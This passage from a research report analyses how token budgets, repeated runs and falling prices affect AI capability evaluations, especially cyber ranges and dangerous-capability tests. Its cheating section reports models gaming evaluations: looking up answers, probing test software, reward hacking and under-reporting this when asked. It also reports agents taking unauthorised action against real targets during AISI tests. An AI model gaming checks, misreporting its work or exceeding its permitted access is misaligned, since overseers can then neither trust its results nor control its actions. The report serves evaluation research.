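| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | TechInformed |

Ten runs are too few to rank the models that finished, because three successes in ten are consistent with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

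Whether a model could finish such a range by sheer number of tries depends on its ability to detect its own progress. Suppose each of the 32 steps takes ten tries on average. If the model can tell when a step has worked, it needs about 320 tries in all. If it found out only at the end whether everything had worked, it would need all 32 steps to go right in one pass, which happens once in 10^32 attempts. The test software reported only whether the whole task was complete, so models had to work out from the network's responses whether each step had succeeded. A long run can therefore include a lot of trial and error and still depend on the model's judgement about what has worked.

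Weaker models get less far with the same token budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the best models of its day, and GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but this helps only if some of those runs get past the point where the model usually stalls.

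The range is also easier than a well-defended network because it has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, so a failed run only uses up tokens. With a 30% success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But if each failure had an even chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding would be only 46%, however many attempts the attacker planned to make. An attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit is in a better position, since trying once at each of 100 similar networks would still produce about 30 break-ins at a 30% success rate.

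AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from a few months earlier, never did. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were much below 75%.

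Within eight months, models went from finishing a weakly defended network three times in ten to reliably finishing a harder one. As with the programming contests, the first unreliable successes were a good indication of what later models would do. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on the harder range would have been a poor basis for predicting how its successor would perform.

### The same treatment for seven benchmarks

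McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets have the same effect on other kinds of task. They ran three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made five runs per task with oracle feedback and five without. For the cyber tests, they reused AISI's data, which covers ten models on the short tasks and five on "The Last Ones", again with five runs per task.

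| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
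| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| AISI's short security tasks | 71 | 2.5 million | 50 million | Still rising at the limit for all ten models |
| "The Last Ones" | 1 | – | 100 million | Still rising at the limit for three of five models |

The two gains of 0.3 points are small for different reasons. HealthBench scores had levelled off within a small budget, while the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro was already large enough to capture most of the gain. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because it is based on only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points.

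McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. If long runs were only a way of making more attempts, splitting the tokens should do about as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it added only 2.8 points on average, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. For those models, longer runs helped them work through problems in a way that fresh attempts couldn't replace. The study didn't repeat this comparison on the cyber tests, where it would be just as useful.

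Long runs don't always beat separate attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how agents' solutions to open-ended tasks improved with more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than independent samples would have. Past human contestants on such tasks had improved at an increasing rate.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A rising score can mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separate these:

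- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

The rule requiring two successes is meant to exclude lucky ones. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task in any one run has a 23% chance of at least one success in five runs, but only a 2% chance of at least two. The rule also excludes some real ability. At a 30% success rate, which Mythos Preview first achieved on "The Last Ones", a model would get fewer than two successes in five runs slightly more than half the time.

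For each benchmark, they estimated how these measures changed between the oldest and the newest model tested, for tasks of average difficulty. The last column converts their log-scale estimates into percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short security tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
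| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | +10 points | −19% |

The paper concludes that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability across the benchmarks. On the security tasks, however, they also became much more efficient, and the newest model used about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. Part of that difference may come from which tasks each model could solve, but on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest still used only about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

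A single score doesn't show whether a model solved a task by making many blind attempts. A model that did so should use many tokens and succeed inconsistently. On the security tasks, newer models succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens, and they also did better with the largest budgets. However, these are averages over whole sets of tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than the models before them on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

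### When someone confirms the right answer

AISI's security tests use oracle feedback, so a model learns at once when it has submitted the right string. Whether this is fair depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points with such feedback and 9.3 points without it.

The way the runs ended may explain this. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way. When told that an answer was wrong, models often tried another. They needed 13 submissions to get most of the benefit, compared with three on FrontierMath. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, where a model could work through the options, but a short-answer expert question may still have only a dozen or so plausible answers.

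Outside a test, someone who asks an expert-level question usually has nobody to reject the first dozen answers, and if they did, they could ask that person instead. The 25.2 points therefore overstate what a user would gain, and even the 9.3 is too high, because the test counted any correct submission.

McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback most realistic where an external check already exists, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. Break-ins mostly fit this description, because an intruder can usually tell when they have reached the protected data. Software repair fits it only partly. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, but the feedback came from the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer fixing a new bug rarely has equivalent tests.

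A real attacker could also tell when an attempt had worked, but could not keep failing without consequences. The feedback in AISI's tests therefore inflates the scores much less than the lack of defenders does.

### How the budget changes the trend

AISI also tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it can complete with a given reliability. AISI uses a reliability of 80%. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed at four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months at that budget. In November 2025, it had estimated eight months.

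The budget matters because longer tasks need more tokens. For its own security tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve the same task. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Scores also rise smoothly with the budget partly because each increase brings slightly longer tasks within range.

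AISI estimated that the best models in mid-2026 had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. At one doubling every 4.7 months, model improvements would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold increase. But the token budget grew 20-fold, and given the relation between tokens and human time, the horizon should have grown at least as much if models had failed only because they ran out of tokens. They must also have failed for reasons that more tokens didn't fix.

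Measured progress was also faster with the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubled every four months at the smaller budget would double every two and a half months at the larger one. Newer models get more out of extra tokens, so a low limit holds them back the most. An evaluator who kept the old budget to make results comparable would detect real progress but underestimate its speed.

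The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the figures. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is beyond what AISI measured directly. In May, AISI had written that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The 2-hour figure is also puzzling, because Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. The later estimates come from a different statistical fit, which may explain the gap, but they show how much such estimates depend on the method when a test has too few hard tasks.

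### Cheating, and whether longer runs invite it

A model can also earn the point without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Common examples were looking up solutions online and probing the test software for the answer. AISI used another language model to search the records of its security tests for cheating, and every model it examined had attempted it in some runs.

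According to AISI's chart, as reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. Asking the models about the cheating was little help, since they often failed to mention the attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time. The rates are probably too low, because the monitoring model misses some cases.

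Cheating attempts inflate a score only if they succeed and nobody notices. AISI reads the records behind its published results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has raised any of them. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at 50% reliability, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Dropping those runs gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than a year. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

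AISI's post doesn't break the rates down by run length, so it can't show whether larger budgets lead to more cheating. They could, because longer runs give a model more opportunities to cheat. If a model had a 1% chance of trying something forbidden in every million tokens, it would do so in about 2.5% of runs of 2.5 million tokens and 39% of runs of 50 million. The chance may also rise during a run, once the honest approaches have failed.

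Experiments in other settings mostly support this. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models software tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on ordinary versions of the tasks from 80% to 83%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games with a deliberate loophole. Some models never used it. Those that did often needed several games to find it, and then used it almost every time, so a longer run gives a model more time to find a loophole.

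Length may not be the main cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models cheated more on tasks with more steps, but the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first that the models could not check for themselves, and then levelled off. Difficulty also matters. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and report that a task seemed faulty. The most persistent cheating AISI found was also on a task that a configuration error had made impossible.

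AISI had a more serious version of the problem that summer. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 security runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

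The records of successes that appear only above 10 million tokens therefore need the closest reading. These successes come from the hardest tasks and the longest runs, where a model has had the most time to find a shortcut and the most failures to push it towards one. But reading the records may not be enough. *BenchShield* (2026) found cheating in 314 of the 456 agent runs it examined, but the ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt to cheat had affected the score. Repeating the task with the suspected shortcut closed would be a better check, and at $10 to $60 a run it would cost little, since only a small share of tasks would need it.

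## Which budget dangerous-capability tests should use

AISI can afford large budgets and repeated tests on its short security tasks because each run costs at most $60. Choosing a budget is harder when a model passes a test at $10,000 a task but fails it at $10.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If they rely on the $10 result, they may give the capability to anyone with $10,000 to spend. If they rely on the $10,000 result, they have to pay for the more expensive tests and may restrict a useful model over a capability that hardly anyone would pay to use.

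### Ordinary budgets and plateaus

Testing with the budgets customers use is the cheapest option, and it measures the product as people will use it. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes a stricter version in which developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model and run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs.

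A limit on one call doesn't stop anyone from making a thousand calls, which can turn a rare success into a likely one. Caparelli Piochi notes that a single job for an agent can already involve hundreds of calls. For models that anyone can download, he proposes disclosure instead, because the developer doesn't control how people run them. The largest budget for sale is therefore a sensible minimum for a test, but an attacker can exceed it.

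Brown proposed in his 2026 talk that evaluators plot performance against compute, and that companies update their preparedness frameworks to "account for realistic high-compute use". These frameworks set out which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. With a curve, a developer could no longer report only the $10 result, and readers could tell a model that passes at $20 from one that needs $10,000. The developer would still have to decide which part of the curve calls for safeguards.

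If testers raise the budget until the score stops rising, they don't have to guess how large a budget anyone will use. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. Once it has, a low score probably reflects the model and its scaffold more than the budget.

There is some evidence that such plateaus exist. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark scores with the number of tokens used, for models released in successive half-years. Returns diminished in every period, although on most benchmarks the budget that produced the best scores grew over time. However, each point on the paper's curves is the average score of the ten best models in that range of token use. The curves mostly compare different models, so they can't show where a single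 model's score would level off with more tokens.

For a capable agent on a long task, the plateau may be too expensive to reach. Most of AISI's cyber curves were still rising at the largest budgets it tried. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At $10,000 a run, a test with 100 tasks and five runs per task would cost $5 million for a single model. Cottier (2025) guessed in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

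Evaluators can save some of this money by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Early stopping is less suited to dangerous-capability tests, because a single rare success may be what evaluators need to find. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row, which looks like a stable score of zero. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

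### What a given attacker could spend

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the absolute limit of a model's capability is becoming too hard to find by testing. They write that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Eliciting a capability means getting the best performance out of a model, with good prompts, tools and enough compute. On this view, the $10,000 result matters if a plausible attacker has $10,000 for the task, so the answer may differ between a lone fraudster and a state.

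Choosing the attacker's budget is partly guesswork, but some official figures exist. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the outside attackers that companies should protect their models against. They are roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code doesn't apply this definition to capability tests. If evaluators did, €1 million would buy more than 10,000 of AISI's longest runs, which AISI says cost $85 each.

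A budget in dollars can also understate an attacker's resources, since someone using stolen accounts or hardware may pay nothing for computation. An attacker can also switch to a weaker model that has no safeguards and run it for longer. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Weaker models often need a larger increase than that. On GPQA Diamond, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 1.6 million tokens, 14 times as many, to match what larger models scored with 111,000. Many attackers could still afford this, so testers of one company's model should also consider what an attacker could do with the same money and the best downloadable model.

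Another way to judge a budget is to compare it with what a person would charge for the same work. A $10,000 run is cheap if it replaces $200,000 of expert labour, but not if it replaces $500. METR represents ability as a curve of score against spending, for both agents and people, and expects the agents' curve to flatten sooner on most current tasks. Hiring people becomes the better buy where the two curves cross. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* gives two possible reasons for rising costs per task. Models may now finish larger jobs, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same job.

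An expert's wage is a weak upper limit on what an attacker would spend on running a model, though. The attacker may be unable to find an expert who will help, and anyone they approach might report them, so they could rationally spend many times that wage on the model.

### What companies and the EU have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) comes close to requiring the largest available budget. It commits the company to testing with the "highest-capability tier of system settings" and the best scaffolds then available. It treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. This describes a score that is still rising with budget well, but it doesn't tell evaluators how much higher the score could go. A user can also exceed the budget of a single run at the highest setting by running it many times.

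OpenAI partly makes up for this with safety margins. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws on advanced AI, reports that it has treated some models as past a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out. It did something similar with Astra in August 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have reached Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold, so OpenAI applied its strictest controls. A margin like this requires no extra computation, but if it is too wide, it restricts models that were safe. OpenAI also promised to revise its framework but did not set a budget for tests.

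In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to cover the systems that people will probably build with the model. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Because others may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk, it concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence.

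Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes cost in some of its definitions of danger. A model can cross the threshold for automated AI research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". A model that could do the work only at 50 times the cost would not meet that condition, but it could still cross the threshold if automation dramatically sped up AI research, whatever the cost. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy considers a well-resourced team, such as one with "millions of dollars available" and recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team could easily afford a capability that costs $10,000 a task.

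These definitions give an evaluator more guidance than the word "appropriate" does. They depend on the type of harm, so the same $10,000 result could count under one threshold but not another.

The EU code, which companies can voluntarily use to comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most explicit about test-time compute. Its Appendix 3.2 lists adapting test-time compute as one way to avoid underestimating a model. Companies must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario under study, and also match how they expect people to use the model. Another appendix requires a compute budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but none of these provisions gives a figure.

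In practice, developers may use far smaller budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked developers' reports against Appendix 3.2. Its examples of adapting test-time compute include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries on average, it has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

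Companies also have to decide when more compute calls for a new assessment. Google's Gemini 3, for example, has a Deep Think mode that works on several ideas in parallel before answering. Under the EU code, an increase in test-time compute that materially changes a model's capabilities is a reason to update the report on its risks. Google's framework requires another full assessment if a new version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for its safety.

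But a skilled user might be able to build much the same thing by sampling the ordinary model many times. If so, the new mode adds little danger of its own, and the mistake was testing the ordinary model with too small a budget. The new mode does, however, make the capability available to people who couldn't have built the scaffold themselves.

### Falling prices

The price of reaching a given score has fallen quickly. Cottier reports Epoch AI estimates ranging from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Ruiloba Portilla gives the median of these estimates as 50-fold. He calculated a median of 73-fold himself from the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

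If prices drop tenfold a year, a capability that costs $1 million per success today will cost $100,000 in a year, $10,000 in two and $1,000 in three. Over the same three years, the $10,000 task would fall to $10. The table shows how long a thousandfold drop would take at other rates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, from algorithms and hardware | 4-fold | 60 months |
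| Gundlach and colleagues, slowest | 5-fold | 52 months |
| Cottier, slowest | 9-fold | 38 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fastest | 10-fold | 36 months |
| Epoch AI's median | 50-fold | 21 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla's median | 73-fold | 19 months |
| Cottier, fastest | 900-fold | 12 months |

The fastest rates may be unreliable. When Ruiloba Portilla weighted his estimates by their statistical precision, the average price fall was 32,000-fold a year. Excluding one score level, where the very expensive early model o1 distorted the trend, cut the figure to 27-fold. Developers also compete on the benchmarks in these studies, so prices for tasks that nobody trains for may fall more slowly.

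More importantly, the model under test gets cheaper much more slowly than these rates imply, because they track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is usually a newer one. If only hardware improved, at the 1.4-fold a year that Forethought assumed, a $10,000 task on the same model would still cost about $3,600 after three years. Better serving software and scaffolds would lower that further, but probably not to $10.

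So there are two reasons to run an expensive test, and they call for different budgets. Suppose that the relevant attackers can spend B on a task, that the price falls by a factor r each year, and that the result should stay valid for T years. The test budget should then be about

B × r^T

For attackers with $1,000, over three years, this gives about $2,700 if r is 1.4 and $1 million if r is 10. The $2,700 test is relevant to deciding whether to release this model, especially if people can download it and the developer can never take it back. The $1 million test indicates what newer models may do for $1,000 in three years. Governments and software companies could use that result to prepare, but it would be a poor reason to restrict today's model.

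Frequent retesting keeps T small. The EU code requires companies to update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In six months, prices would fall 3.2-fold at the tenfold yearly rate and 7-fold at Epoch AI's median rate. But a company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what it can access and do in use) haven't changed, and arguably a large price cut changes none of these. Companies also have to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would fail, and a fall in price to a stated level would be an obvious condition to include.

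One reply is that the best performance keeps getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a person an hour, and billions on work that takes a week. New capabilities will therefore keep appearing first at budgets few people can afford, even as old ones become cheap.

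This is more reassuring for some types of harm than others. If an attacker has to beat a defender who uses the same models, the side with more money may stay ahead, and the defender can find and fix the flaws first. A hospital that never updates its software gets neither benefit. Once a model can break into its network, a cheaper model with the same ability is just as dangerous, even if the newest models are much better.

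### Projecting from cheaper runs

If evaluators could predict a model's score at $10,000 from runs at $10 and $100, they could avoid most of the expense. AISI is developing methods for this, but still lists it as an open question whether they can estimate high-budget performance.

A model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a success rate anywhere from zero to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate were 0.1%, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 tries. Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasts of benchmark curves have the same problem with the hardest tasks.

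In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues made more progress on a related problem, which is that a company may test a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a particular bad behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They then looked at how the largest of these probabilities grew as the number of requests increased, and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests.

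Their method uses a regularity from the statistics of extreme values. If q is the probability for the worst request in a set, −log q tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the set grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, −log q has fallen by a third. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

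This is good evidence that evaluators can forecast some rare events. The method works partly because a language model assigns a probability to any text, so researchers can measure a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for the event to happen. They can't do this for a cyber attack that takes hours and depends on how other machines respond. The forecasts also cover a growing number of different requests, while a high-budget test gives a model more time or more tries on the same task.

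A model given more time may not keep improving, as Tillman (2026) explains in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. During training, a model gets some maximum amount of computation per task. If it has practised with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it may improve up to that length and then stop, which Tillman thinks was true of early reasoning models like o1. Or it may go on improving at a million or a billion tokens, although it never practised at such lengths. He calls this compute extrapolation, and believes developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

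A single very long training task would distort the maximum, so Tillman uses a cut-off N, chosen so that 99% of the training computation went to tasks that used no more than N each. He then proposes two measurements. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain expected from the curve below it. If f is the curve fitted below N, the slope at a budget C is the number s for which

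score at C = f(N) + s × (f(C) − f(N))

For example, suppose a model scores 40% at N, and the fitted curve predicts 60% at ten times N. If it actually scores 50%, the slope is 0.5. A projection from runs with smaller budgets would have overestimated the score by ten points.

Projections can also be too low. A rule of thumb from older models, such as "nothing improves after 100,000 tokens", would badly underestimate a newer model with a high ceiling. Outsiders usually can't tell whether their projection is too high or too low because they don't know N, but developers do and could tell evaluators in confidence. A projection within N is similar to what the model did in training, but a projection to 100 times N needs at least a few runs at that length to support it.

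Evaluators could also test their projections on existing data by hiding the results above 10 million tokens, predicting them from the rest, and checking how often the actual results fall inside the predicted range. Until they have done this for several generations of models, projections are useful for deciding which expensive tests to run but are a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

### When rare successes can do harm

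A capability that appears only after many failures is dangerous only if the attacker can easily recognise a success and can tolerate the failures. Prices and token limits don't measure how much failures reduce the attacker's chances.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a probability d of ending the whole effort, for example because a defender notices. Let P be the chance of eventual success. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails without consequences and is back at the start, so

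P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

and therefore

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this gives a chance of about 17%, even if the attacker has unlimited money. If failures had no consequences, the chance would be 100%. The table shows other combinations.

| Success rate per attempt | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 67% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% | 18% |
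| 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |

When successes are rare, the attacker has a better than even chance only if p is larger than roughly d. Reliability therefore matters much more to the attacker than to someone searching for a proof. At d = 5%, raising the model's success rate per attempt from 1% to 10% increases the attacker's chance from 17% to 69%.

The same calculation limits how many tries are worth testing. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, an attacker makes about 17 attempts on average and has a 0.2% chance of making more than 100. A pass@1,000 score would describe a situation this attacker almost never reaches. But this limit applies to one attacker and one target. If 50 people each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%.

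Tests of the ability to find software flaws should use very large budgets and many samples. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can often run their own copy, where failed attempts alert nobody and a crash or successful break-in is easy to detect. If an attempt takes ten minutes and 100 copies run at once, 1,000 attempts take less than two hours. Using the flaw against a defended network is riskier because failed attempts can set off alarms, so that part of a test should stop after a realistic number of alarms.

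Laboratory biology differs at almost every step. If one attempt took two weeks, 1,000 attempts in a row would take 38 years. Each would also use up materials, and some could injure the person doing the work or attract attention. Success can be hard to recognise, and when an experiment fails, a novice may be unable to tell whether the instructions were wrong or they carried them out badly. AISI expects extra compute to help less where feedback is "absent, delayed, or noisy", and laboratory work often has all of these problems. A model that writes 1,000 plausible procedures, one of which works, is therefore of little use to a novice.

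Biology tests should still allow large budgets, because a model can reason for a long time before giving one answer, without using up any experiments. If $10,000 of reasoning makes that answer much more reliable, the $10,000 result is the one that matters. A sensible biology test would allow long runs but only a few submitted answers, without telling the model which were correct. It should also cover help with diagnosing a failed experiment, since that could make each later attempt more likely to succeed.

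The contrast will weaken as laboratories automate. One Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework covers a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Such a system could run experiments in parallel and measure the results itself. Failures would then be much less of an obstacle, so a test that allowed only a few answers would underestimate the danger.

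## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A safety tester can ask what an attacker would achieve with a model without deciding whether the model itself is competent. But anyone who says that a model can repair programs or prove theorems needs some idea of what "can" means. Some philosophers and AI researchers judge this by reliable success, and some by quick learning. Others consider how the system arrives at its answers, or only what the results cost.

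### Reliable success when a model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the old idea that a person has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. They adapt this to say that a language model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across many examples of the task whenever it tries. The conditions include the prompt, the way the software picks tokens and any tools used with the model. So failing with one bad prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, just as missing one forgery in bad light doesn't prove that a vase expert can't recognise forgeries.

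A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if doing that task is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't imply a will or intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for it by changing the question. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If a model is told in the prompt to answer 57 whatever the question is, it gets the original sum right but fails the test. The evaluator throws out such answers and counts successes among the rest, so the evidence is weak if few answers remain.

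The test has limits, which they acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the text matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test might also count a model as able to write hate speech even if training had stopped it from ever trying, because it would succeed if it tried. One possible fix is to count only actions that the model has a real probability of taking.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a language model could give, yet it has almost no abilities. They don't say how often a model must succeed, though Cover@τ would let an evaluator state a figure. The standard depends on the capability, and they accept that for a harmful one, a single case may be cause for concern.

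### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet's 2019 definition, which ARC Prize uses, treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it has had and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that ARC systems with similar scores could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

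ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies the definition by counting moves in unfamiliar games. It lists data, time, computation and risk as resources, but uses the number of moves as a proxy for all of them. The measure doesn't count computation between moves, so it leaves out the test-time compute that people argued about when o3 solved the earlier puzzles.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. On a typical cleared level, it used about 77% as many moves as the human baseline. It did this partly by writing complete search programs in Python and then playing several moves at once. Because the measure counts only moves, a chess program that examined a billion positions before each move would look just as economical.

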